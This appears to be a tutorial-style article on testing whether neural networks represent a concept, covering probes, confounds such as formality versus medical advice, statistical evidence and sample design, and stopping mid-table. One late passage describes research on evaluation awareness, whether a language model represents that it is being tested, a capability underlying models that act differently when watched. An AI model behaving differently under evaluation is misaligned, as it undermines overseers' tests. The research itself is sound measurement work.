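# Testing whether a model has a concept: using many samples, and how many are enough

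## What it means to test a model for a concept

Concept testing is part of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. A researcher takes a property people can name, such as "this picture shows a dog" or "this text gives medical advice", and looks for evidence that a trained model has that concept. The researcher usually runs many inputs through the model, some with the property and some without, and checks whether a quantity measured in the model separates the two groups.

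A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. As it processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called the layer's activations. The list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Suppose somebody claims that a direction in one layer represents "this text gives medical advice", because texts that give such advice land further along it than other texts do. A direction that responds to formality would give much the same result, because a lot of medical advice is written in a formal style.

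### Concepts, readouts and presence

In a test, a concept is a function that gives every input a label. For example, $c(x)$ could be 1 when the text $x$ gives medical advice and 0 when it doesn't. "Take ibuprofen with food" gets a 1 and "my aunt is a pharmacist" gets a 0. People will disagree about "honey always helped my cough". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows for this by letting the label be a probability, such as the share of raters who see the concept in the input.

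Nobody can write $c$ down for every possible text. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes two ways of defining a concept, either by the properties a thing must have to fall under it or by pointing at the things that do. A test uses the second way. As de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) put it in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, the dataset gives the concept its meaning. So if every medical advice text in the dataset is formal and every other text is chatty, the labels fit "formal text" exactly as well as "medical advice", and no computation on those samples can settle which one the researcher meant.

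A readout is a function of the model that returns one number per input. It can be the activation of a single neuron or the position along a direction, $s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the list of activations and $w$ is a list of weights that fixes the direction. Oikarinen and colleagues accept any single-number function of the input, including the features of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits a layer's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once). The model's own answer to "does this text give medical advice?" also works, with yes as 1 and no as 0.

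Running the model on $n$ texts gives us $n$ readouts, and every concept test compares these with the texts' $n$ labels. The concept is present in a readout, for a given population of texts, to the degree that the readout separates texts with label 1 from texts with label 0. A direction that separates posts on a health forum by label may not separate legal contracts.

### Four claims in one sentence

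"The model has the concept" can mean at least four things, and papers slide between them.

1. Decodability: someone can work out from the activations whether the text gives medical advice.
2. Tracking: one particular direction or neuron follows medical advice, and doesn't follow something else.
3. Use: the model relies on that information when it produces its output.
4. Behaviour: the model's answers are the ones to expect from a system that has the concept.

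Decodability is the easiest claim to support. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations, and check whether it beats guessing on texts not used in training. If it does, the activations contain information about the label. A failed probe is harder to interpret because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, either the information is missing or the probe is too simple to find it. Even a successful probe doesn't single out a direction, since it may combine thousands of activations in whatever way works. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) also warn, in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, that the part of the space that carries a concept may not be unique.

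To show that a readout tracks a concept, one has to hold the concept fixed and vary whatever it is likely to be confused with. For medical advice, the readout should stay the same when a formal advice text is rewritten casually, and drop when the advice is replaced with a formal paragraph about something else. Accuracy alone can't replace this test, and Klein (2026) gives a two-line proof in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let $T$ be 1 for medical advice and $N$ be 1 for formal style, with both 0 otherwise, and let the two readouts be $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $s_2$ is 1.5 for formal advice, 1 for casual advice, 0.5 for other formal text and 0 for other casual text. Both readouts rank every advice text above every other text, so both separate them perfectly, but only $s_2$ changes when the style changes and the advice doesn't.

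This happens in real models too. Klein trained probes for "the service was good" on restaurant reviews in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90 percent of the time. For probes of Qwen2.5-7B with statistically equal accuracy, rewriting only the food opinion moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good and bad service. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the systematic shift.

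The evidence that a single neuron tracks a concept is often thin. Freiesleben revisited a well-known study of image models that matched individual units to concepts by overlap (the image area where both the unit and the concept appear, divided by the area where either does). A unit counted as a detector if its overlap was at least 4 percent, and the best examples reached about 30 percent. In one network, up to 37 different units counted as "airplane" detectors, so it is hard to say in what sense any one of them represents airplanes.

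To test whether a model uses a piece of information, we have to change or delete it inside the model and watch the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, an early language model, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained linear probes for a grammatical property, deleted the directions the probes found, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94 to 62 percent, while deleting the same number of random directions as a control cut it only to 90 percent. A probe could also identify with 85 percent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the most common label. When that information was deleted, word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent, and it fell by less than a point when the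 target word was hidden from the model. So a model can contain information that a probe reads easily but that barely affects the output.

Even a direction that does influence the output can be a poor guide to what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split one such direction, a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects.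 Swapping some middle-layer activations changes the predicted count, although probes recover little of the count from them.

Behaviour is easy to test because it takes only questions and answers, but the results are easy to overinterpret. A model might answer questions about medical advice correctly by reacting to words like "dose". It might also answer the direct question badly yet use the information for something the tester never checks, such as choosing a tone of voice. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, examined behaviour, decoding and use together for the realization effect, in which people take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is still on paper or already settled. Language models' bets changed with that framing, though not in the human pattern. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction built from 756 pairs of prompts also separated "paper" from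 "settled" on new prompts. Adding that direction to the activations at five different strengths did not change the median bet.

A probe can fail even when the model behaves well. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model could choose competently between two actions, but a probe for the relevant information failed to beat simple baselines. A follow-up found that the design had made the probe insensitive to the identity of the labels, so its failure didn't prove that the model lacked the representation.

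### An early specification

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tried to write down what a system must do before anyone credits it with concepts, in the form of pass-or-fail checks like those programmers write for software. They started from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts act as causes in the mind, apply to things in the world and combine into larger concepts, and that people learn many of them and share them. Out of these five conditions they made four tests. (They left learning out, on the ground that hardly anyone disputes it.)

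Their task uses synthetic pictures in 18 invented classes with names like "dax" and "blick". Each class combines one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical, ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval, polygon) and one of two outlines (clean, fuzzy), so eight atomic concepts generate all 18. A dax, for example, is a horizontal row of clean-edged ovals. Because the researchers invented the classes, they know the right structure of every concept. They ran five image models, three of them pretrained on other data.

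The test of grounding is behavioural, in that a model's label must change when the ovals in a picture are changed to rectangles and everything else stays the same. The models got about 98 percent right on this test. When 99 percent of each class's training pictures shared a colour, the pretrained models fell to 75 percent on pictures that broke the pattern, where guessing would get 5.6 percent. Colour is a confound here, as formal style is for medical advice.

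The "token of type" test is a strict form of decodability in which a probe trained to detect "vertical" in some classes must also detect it in classes it was not trained on. Probes trained on only one class per concept scored about 75 percent, and probes with more varied training scored higher. To test modularity, the researchers deleted one concept, such as layout, from the activations. A probe should then fail to detect layout but still detect shape and outline, and this was mostly the case.

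Every model failed the test of causality. Deleting layout from the activations should have left the classifier that names the pictures unable to tell apart two classes that differ only in layout, but it could still do so far above chance. The classifier may have relied on a different part of the activations than the probe did, perhaps a separate representation of "dax" as a whole. But Lovering and Pavlick deleted only the most prominent linear direction for each concept, and when they deleted more, performance on all concepts fell together. They say they can't tell whether the representation is flawed or the deletion tool failed. The same caveat applies to most tests of whether a model uses a concept, since a null result may only mean that the intervention didn't work.

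### What philosophers ask for

Philosophers of science have reached a similar standard. Freiesleben says a part of a model represents a concept only if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or altering it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. By this standard, the medical-advice direction must track the concept, and the model must use the direction in making its prediction.

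Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, is concerned with an earlier step, naming the concept. If a test matches a neuron against a fixed list of concepts, the best match may be wrong because the true concept may not be on the list. Where people see an aeroplane, the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the same pictures fit both descriptions. Räz thinks that combining several methods and using synthetic data would help to some extent.

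A third requirement is that the representation can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding that includes this, and also requires that activations carry information about a property and that the system use it. For example, the model would misrepresent a formal tax letter if the letter pushed the medical-advice direction up and led the model to add a health warning. If no input could count as a mistake, the direction would just mean "whatever pushes this direction up". Whether the definition should include this requirement is open to dispute, and the paper leaves it out.

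### The steps of a test

With the claim settled, the procedure is short. For the medical-advice direction it goes like this.

1. Choose samples, say 100 texts that give medical advice and 100 that don't, with formal and casual texts in both groups.
2. Label them. Raters can read each text, or its origin can stand in for a label, at some cost in errors.
3. Run the model on every text and store the layer's activations.
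4. Take the readout, here the position along the direction. If the direction itself came from labelled samples, these 200 texts must be new ones.
5. Score how well the readout separates the two groups.
6. Compare the score with what chance would give. Even a random direction will separate 200 texts a little.
7. Decide, by a rule written down before the results came in. "Undecided" should be one of the options.

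As written, this procedure tests tracking, provided that step 5 also compares formal with casual texts inside each group. It tests decodability if a newly trained probe replaces the fixed direction, and behaviour if the model's answers replace it. Testing use requires a change to step 3. The model runs twice on each text, once unmodified and once with the direction deleted, and the score is the difference between the two outputs.

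### Reading the result

We can turn a readout into a yes or no by choosing a threshold and saying that the readout fires when its value is above that threshold. For example, the 200 texts might come out as follows.

| | Gives medical advice | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Readout fires | 80 | 10 |
| Readout does not fire | 20 | 90 |

The hit rate is the share of positive samples on which the readout fires, 80 out of 100. The false-alarm rate is the same share among the negative samples, 10 out of 100. Precision is the share of texts that give medical advice among those on which the readout fires, 80 out of 90, or 89 percent. Precision depends on how common the concept is. Among 10,000 texts of which 1 percent give medical advice, the same readout would fire on about 80 of the 100 that do and about 990 of the others, and precision would fall to 7 percent.

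None of these figures is safe alone. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Test it for "animal" and precision is perfect, although the neuron misses half the animals. Test it for "dog" and the hit rate is perfect, although one firing in three is a cat. (Their paper treats the label as a prediction of the neuron, which swaps the names: its "recall" is what is here precision.)

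AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive sample gets a higher readout than a randomly chosen negative one. If three advice texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three other texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the advice text scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.89. A readout no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

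These numbers all come from samples, and different samples would have given different numbers. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. For 80 hits in 100, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.87. If the test were repeated many times with new samples, 95 percent of the intervals computed this way would contain the true hit rate.

The null hypothesis is the explanation that the test is meant to rule out, usually that the readout is unrelated to the label. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose we draw five random pairs, each with one advice text and one other text, and the advice text scores higher in all five. Under the null hypothesis, the advice text has an even chance of scoring higher in each pair, so the probability of five out of five is 1/32, a p-value of about 0.03.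 The p-value is not the probability that the concept is absent, which also depends on how plausible the concept was beforehand.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a concept present at a given strength. Suppose the direction has a true AUROC of 0.8, and we declare the concept present only if the example with the concept scores higher than the one without it in all five of five pairs. The test's power is then $0.8^5$, or about 33 percent, so it would miss a fairly strong direction about two times out of three.

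## Why many samples say more than one

The five-pair test misses concepts the model has so often because it requires a perfect score from a readout that makes mistakes. A better test allows for mistakes and accounts for how much evidence each sample provides.

### Adding up hits and misses

Suppose the direction fires on 80 percent of medical-advice texts if it represents the concept, and on 20 percent of them if it doesn't. A hit is then four times as probable if the concept is present as if it is absent. This factor, 0.8/0.2, is the likelihood ratio of a hit. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some data are the odds before, times the likelihood ratio of the data:

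$$\frac{P(\text{present}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{present})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{absent})}$$

If we start with a 10 percent chance that the concept is present, the odds are 1 to 9. One hit raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. A miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and would lower the chance from 10 percent to about 3 percent.

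If ten texts give eight hits and two misses, the odds grow by a factor of $4^8 \times (1/4)^2 = 4^6 = 4{,}096$, which raises the same 10 percent to about 99.8 percent. Eight hits in ten is the typical result when the concept is present. When it is absent, the direction still fires on a given advice text one time in five, but it gets eight or more hits in ten only about once in 13,000 tests.

The calculation assumes that we know the two rates. If a direction that doesn't represent the concept fires on 40 percent of advice texts rather than 20, the same eight hits multiply the odds by 28, and the final probability is 76 percent. A confound can weaken the evidence much more. If the direction responds only to formality, firing on 80 percent of formal texts and 20 percent of casual ones, and nine in ten of the advice texts are formal, it will fire on 74 percent of the advice texts. Eight hits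 in ten then multiply the odds of the concept over this alternative by only 1.1, raising the probability from 10 percent to 11.

The formula also assumes that the samples are independent, since otherwise we can't multiply the ratios. The model may react the same way to ten rewordings of one leaflet. Ten hits would then be only as much evidence as one, a factor of 4, but the formula would give a factor of more than a million.

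*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to labels. Paid raters judged whether pictures contained a concept and were wrong about 13 percent of the time, so each "yes" multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.87/0.13, or 6.7. For a concept found in 1 percent of pictures, two yeses and a no give a probability of only 6 percent, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three yeses give 75 percent. Combining ratings by Bayes' rule cut the number needed for a given accuracy by about a factor of five. But the 13 percent comes from clear-cut concepts such as "lizard". With something as vague as medical advice, raters would probably err more often and on the same texts, so neither the 13 percent error rate nor the assumption that errors are independent would hold.

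### Averaging graded readouts

Counting hits discards information, because a text just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it. We can compare average readouts instead. Suppose the readouts in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for advice texts is 0.5 higher than the average for other texts. If we pick one text from each group at random, the advice text will have the higher readout only 64 percent of the time.

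Averaging helps because independent deviations partly cancel. If one readout has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of $n$ readouts has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. The standard deviation of the average, known as its standard error, is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many texts. With $\sigma = 1$ and 100 texts in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.14, and a gap of 0.5 is easy to see.

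In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) derived error bounds that shrink at the same $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate for accuracy, AUROC and several other measures, provided the samples are independent. Simulations matched this rate. But when a concept appeared in only one input in 1,000, the hit rate and AUROC converged much more slowly than precision, because even a large dataset contained few positive samples.

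### What the top ten can hide

If a single text lies far along the direction, several of its features could explain why. A leaflet on ibuprofen is medical, but it is also formal and full of numbers.

Many claims about neurons rest on only slightly more evidence than this. A researcher runs a large corpus through the model, keeps the ten or so texts that activate the neuron most, and looks for what they have in common. The corpus may contain 100,000 texts, but the conclusion rests on about ten from the top of the neuron's activation range. Those ten can't show whether other texts have the concept but don't activate the neuron, or lack the concept but activate it only a little less strongly. At best, they give an estimate of precision at a very high threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues make this objection to studies in which raters see only the pictures that activate a neuron most.

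*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated method gave the explanation "stop" a high score, because the word is present whenever the feature is active. But the feature doesn't respond to "stop" in general, and noticing this requires examples of "stop" in other phrases.

### The BERT illusion

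Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading top-ten lists can be. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages collected for a question-answering task, a random selection from Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they stored the 768 final-layer activations at a marker that BERT uses to summarise the sentence. They then found the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron.

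On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect people asking what a song means. On the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one dataset would have found a clear and convincing answer, but a different one for each dataset.

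Annotators judged sets of ten sentences to measure how common this was, without knowing how the researchers had picked them. Some sets contained the top sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, others contained those for one of 33 random directions, and 29 contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80 percent of the neuron sets, 82 percent of the random-direction sets and 14 percent of the random sentence sets. Across the four datasets, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

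The top sentences for a random direction looked as meaningful as those for a neuron, even though we have no reason to think a random direction represents anything in particular. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the paper reporting this result gives no confidence intervals. A standard 95 percent interval for 20 sets out of 25 runs from 61 to 91 percent, so the neurons may be somewhat better or worse than random directions. The interval for random sentences, about 6 to 31 percent, is well below the results for both neurons and random directions.

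Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region in each dataset. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest are often neighbours and share a topic whatever the direction. People are also good at finding patterns, although one annotator reported an average of 1.6 per direction and another 0.56. Outliers contributed too. The most unusual 1 percent of Quora questions filled 48 percent of the top places, but the illusion persisted without them.

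They did find some directions with a stable meaning. They sorted all the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs passed this check, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent passed in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce. Most of the associations found in one dataset therefore didn't hold in all four, even though each was based on tens of thousands of sentences.

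Later papers respond to the illusion differently. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may be free of it, because the paper studies neurons that promote one specific next word and draws texts from a corpus with many sources. It concedes that the problem could return if a neuron's top texts all came from one part of that corpus. Shi and colleagues see a second corpus as a way to reject a description, and treat whether the model uses the direction as a separate question.

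Labels can also differ between datasets and each be partly right. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that neurons in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet typically activate in several unrelated contexts. Each dataset may then reveal part of what a neuron does, and the mistake is to treat that part as the whole.

The method is still unstable when automated. In the automated version, one language model describes a sparse-autoencoder feature from examples and another scores the description. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that average scores could look steady while the scores of individual features varied widely. With one scoring method, the average for a small model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four corpora. But for three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features on one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten best on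 another draw from the same corpus about as much as chance would predict. Averaging over a couple of hundred features cancels the noise in their individual scores, so a steady average doesn't show that any one feature's score is reliable.

### Three kinds of repetition

"We repeated the test 1,000 times" can mean that the researchers used 1,000 different inputs, drew 1,000 random outputs for one input, or rebuilt the test 1,000 times. People often confuse these, but each reduces a different kind of uncertainty.

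A claim about a concept covers a whole population of texts, so it needs to be tested on many different inputs. This reduces the uncertainty about texts the researcher didn't pick.

Random outputs matter when the readout is the model's answer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a yes on one run and a no on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise, and calls the variation from one question to another data noise. Their variances, $V_{\text{pred}}$ and $V_{\text{data}}$, add up to the total variance of a single answer. With $N$ independent texts and $K$ answers to each, the average therefore has variance

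$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{data}}+\frac{V_{\text{pred}}}{K}\right)$$

Increasing $K$ shrinks only the prediction noise. Suppose a model recognises medical advice correctly 90 percent of the time on half of all texts and 50 percent of the time on the other half. Its true accuracy is 70 percent, $V_{\text{data}}$ is 0.04 and $V_{\text{pred}}$ is 0.17. Here are three ways to spend 1,000 answers:

| Texts | Answers per text | Standard error of measured accuracy |
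|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |

When new texts are available, adding them is better than sampling more answers to the same ones. Otherwise, extra answers can help a lot, especially when comparing two models on the same questions, because the difficulty of each question then largely cancels out. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, Wang found that the data noise left in such comparisons was typically less than half the prediction noise. The same reasoning should apply to comparing one model's answers with and without a deleted direction. Repeated runs don't help when measuring activations, because a fixed text gives the same activations each time, apart from rounding.

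Refitting matters when the researcher has to build the readout from samples. A concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction in a layer that separates positive samples from random ones, and it differs slightly for every random set. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves under mild conditions that, when the positive samples are fixed, the CAV's variance falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random samples.

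A score computed from the CAV may not stabilize as the CAV does. The TCAV score is the share of inputs from some class, such as pictures of zebras, for which a small step along the CAV ("stripes") would raise the model's score for that class. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a user who gets 0.7 in one run and 0.5, meaning no consistent effect, in the next. When the true effect on an input is zero, the slightest change in the CAV can flip the sign of the measured effect, so the input keeps moving in and out of the count however large $N$ is. *$\alpha$-TCAV* (2026) also warns that the score may stay noisy after the CAV has become stable. Averaging the score over $s$ refits with separate random sets reduces its variance as $1/s$.

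These refits all use the same positive samples, so they can't show how the result would change with different ones. Yan and colleagues resample the whole dataset, drawing inputs with replacement, and search again for the concept that best fits the neuron. They do this 100 times and count how often each concept fits best. But each resample contains only inputs from the original dataset, so resampling the Quora questions would probably still give neuron 221 a label about songs nearly every time.

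### Errors that don't average out

Repetition removes random error, which differs from one repetition to the next. Systematic error is the same every time, so no amount of averaging touches it. If a measurement is off by a constant amount $b$, the expected squared error of an average over $n$ independent samples is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

and only the second term shrinks.

If 0.3 of the earlier 0.5 gap between advice texts and other texts arises because the advice texts are more formal, the concept itself accounts for only 0.2. With 25 texts in each group, the 95 percent interval around a measured gap of 0.5 runs from about −0.05 to 1.05, which includes 0.2. With 10,000 in each group, the interval narrows to between 0.47 and 0.53 and no longer includes the 0.2 that the concept accounts for.

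Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that is labeled as detecting cloudy areas in the lung but actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If that hospital supplied most of the X-rays with cloudy lungs, testing 10,000 more from the same sources would still seem to confirm the label. Thirty X-rays that have the markings but show clear lungs would probably be enough to show that the label is wrong.

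## Choosing samples with and without the concept

The thirty X-rays are more informative than the other 10,000 because they show hospital markings on patients with clear lungs, a combination the others lack. The combinations of properties in a concept test's samples determine what the test can show.

Testing a readout requires positive samples, to check that it responds to the concept, and negative samples, to check whether it also responds to other things. For example, a readout that fires on every text will detect every sample of medical advice, and the fault will only show up when it is run on texts without medical advice, such as football reports.

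### What positives leave out

Labelling a neuron "buffet" implies that it fires on pictures of buffets and on little else. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, object that most studies check only the first half of this claim. They examined an image network trained to recognise scenes, whose last hidden layer has 64 neurons. An automated reasoning method had proposed labels for these neurons using about two million categories derived from Wikipedia. For each label, the researchers used Google image search results as positives and images without the label as negatives.

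They kept only labels for which the neuron fired (had an activation above zero) on more than 80 percent of the positives, so every label below would have passed a test that used only positives.

| Label | Neurons | Fires on images with the label | Fires on images without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 43 | 99.4% | 88.5% |
| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| Skyscraper | 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% |
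| Skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 together | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| Cross walk | 1 | 88.8% | 28.2% |

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* gives neuron 43 two labels, "mountain" and "central reservation" (the strip between two carriageways). Both have hit rates above 95 percent, but only because the neuron fires on nearly everything. Requiring several neurons to fire at once helps a lot for skyscrapers. Raising the threshold also helps a lot. Neuron 43 exceeds 40 percent of its maximum activation on only 19.7 percent of images without a central reservation. But the paper's tables give hit rates only for a threshold of zero, so we can't tell how many central reservations the higher threshold would miss.

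Dalal and colleagues call the false-alarm rate an "error margin" and read it as the chance that a detection is wrong. The rate for buffets is 12.4 percent at a threshold of 20 percent of the maximum. But the chance that a detection is wrong also depends on how rare buffets are. If one image in 100 shows a buffet, a neuron with this false-alarm rate would be wrong in 92 percent of its detections, even if it detected every buffet.

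They then measured the false-alarm rates again on 1,050 images from ADE20K, the scene collection the network was trained on, after paid annotators had added missing labels. Neuron 43 fired on 44.9 percent of images without a central reservation, down from 85.0 percent. The buffet neuron's rate rose from 32.7 to 40.1 percent. Of 132 comparisons, 72 showed a significantly lower rate on the new images. A readout's false-alarm rate therefore depends on which negatives are used to measure it, and changing them can nearly halve the rate.

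### Two properties that always occur together

If every positive text is formal and every negative text is casual, "medical advice" and "formal style" have identical labels. A score depends only on the readouts and the labels, so the two concepts get the same score whichever formula we use. Adding more texts of the same two kinds wouldn't separate them.

This problem arises when researchers take each group from a different dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) created it deliberately in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one meant to test deduction, one induction and one abduction (finding the best explanation). A linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily scored 100 percent too, because the two sets of labels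 were the same.

When they removed from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only format. But the source completely determines the reasoning label, so removing the source would also remove any real trace of the reasoning type. Accuracy would therefore fall to chance even if the probe had detected the reasoning type. With this design, correcting for the confound afterwards can't separate the two explanations.

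A readout built from such samples may also not follow the property the researcher had in mind. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested ways of extracting a property from a model without labelled examples, on tasks where the data supported both an intended prediction and a spurious one. It found that most methods picked up whichever feature was more salient, rather than the one specified in the prompt.

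### Crossing advice with style

The solution is to collect samples of all four combinations: medical advice in a formal style, medical advice in an informal style, other formal text, and other informal text. Here are invented firing rates for the medical-advice direction under two explanations of what it responds to.

| | Formal advice | Casual advice | Other formal text | Other casual text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
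| It responds to advice | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| It responds to formality | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |

If the positives are hospital leaflets and the negatives are forum chat, all the advice is formal and all the other text is casual. Both explanations then predict 80 percent for the leaflets and 10 percent for the chat. Every sample has a likelihood ratio of 1, so adding samples never changes the odds between the two explanations.

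Unlike a leaflet, a casual text that gives advice changes the odds. If the direction fires on it, the odds shift towards "advice" by a factor of 0.8/0.1, or 8. If it doesn't, they shift the other way by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the direction fires on eight of ten independent casual advice texts, the odds shift towards "advice" by a factor of about 830,000.

Real directions seldom respond to only one property. Suppose the four measured rates are 85, 60, 35 and 10 percent, in the order of the table. Advice raises the rate by 50 points among both formal texts (85 − 35) and casual texts (60 − 10). Formality adds 25 points whether or not the text gives advice. The direction therefore responds mainly to advice, but also somewhat to formality. Comparing only leaflets with forum chat would have given a gap of 75 points, the sum of the two effects.

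It is important to look at the individual combinations before averaging, because the average can hide a failure in one of them. If the direction fired on 80% of formal medical advice and 10% of the samples in each other combination, it would detect formal advice but not casual advice. The average effect of advice would still be 35 points, which could be mistaken for a moderately good detector of both.

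Averages are also misleading if the groups have different mixes of style, because a direction that only tracks formality then fires more often in the group with more formal texts. Even when all four combinations are present, we have to compare advice with other text within each style, or collect equal numbers of each combination. A sample with equal numbers no longer has the proportions of ordinary text, so to estimate the hit rate for ordinary text, we have to weight the combinations by how common they are.

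Researchers have used the same design to study evaluation awareness, meaning whether a language model represents that someone is testing it rather than using it. Tests tend to have numbered options and rigid templates, so *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) combines each purpose of a prompt (evaluation or ordinary use) with each format (benchmark or casual). Its ordinary requests in benchmark format are real user queries that another language model rewrote as strict benchmark items. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that probes trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions against chat, mainly tracked format, but that probes trained on pairs in which format no longer predicted purpose picked up a real signal of purpose. Some doubt remains because the combinations of purpose and format came from different sources, and the rewriting model may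 have left its own style in the prompts.

### Correlated concepts

The properties are often strongly correlated but not identical, so the informative combinations exist but are rare. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, studied this in networks trained to report which concepts an image contains. They generated pictures of six 3D shapes, including a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). In one training set, these two always appeared together or not at all. On new pictures where the shapes appeared independently, the network was 99.5 percent accurate for the torus and 43 percent accurate for the icosphere. It had apparently learned to recognize the easier shape and used it to predict the other.

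An ordinary test set can hide this. With a correlation of 0.89 and half the usual training data, the network did well on test pictures that had the same correlation, although it had not learned the icosphere properly. Heidemann and colleagues revealed the problem by comparing accuracy on test pictures with both shapes or neither against accuracy on those with exactly one. A network that has learned both concepts should do about equally well on the two sets. In the running example, the first set corresponds to leaflets and forum chat, and the second to casual advice and to formal text about something else.

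Such samples can be hard to find. In a well-known collection of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 pairs of concepts occurred in all four combinations of present and absent. A stop sign is octagonal and has the word "stop" on it, and no ordinary photograph will show one without the other. Someone has to edit or generate images that do. Editing or generating samples is easier for text than for images of road signs.

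Crossing the concept with one rival also leaves other rivals in place. Heidemann and colleagues studied the digits 1 and 2 on traffic signs, whose labels had a correlation of 0.64. The network was about equally accurate for "1" on the two sets of test images, so comparing them revealed no problem. But erasing the 1 from a sign barely changed the network's output for "1", while erasing the 2 did change it. They suspect more complicated correlations with other features. Crossing every rival is impractical, since a concept and just four yes-or-no rivals make 32 combinations. It is more practical to cross the concept with the one or two most likely rivals and let the others vary as freely as possible.

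### Random, related and matched negatives

Negatives differ in how much they cost and in which explanations they can rule out.

| Negatives | Cost | What they rule out | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random texts | Almost nothing | The readout fires on most texts | It follows something common among the positives but rare elsewhere |
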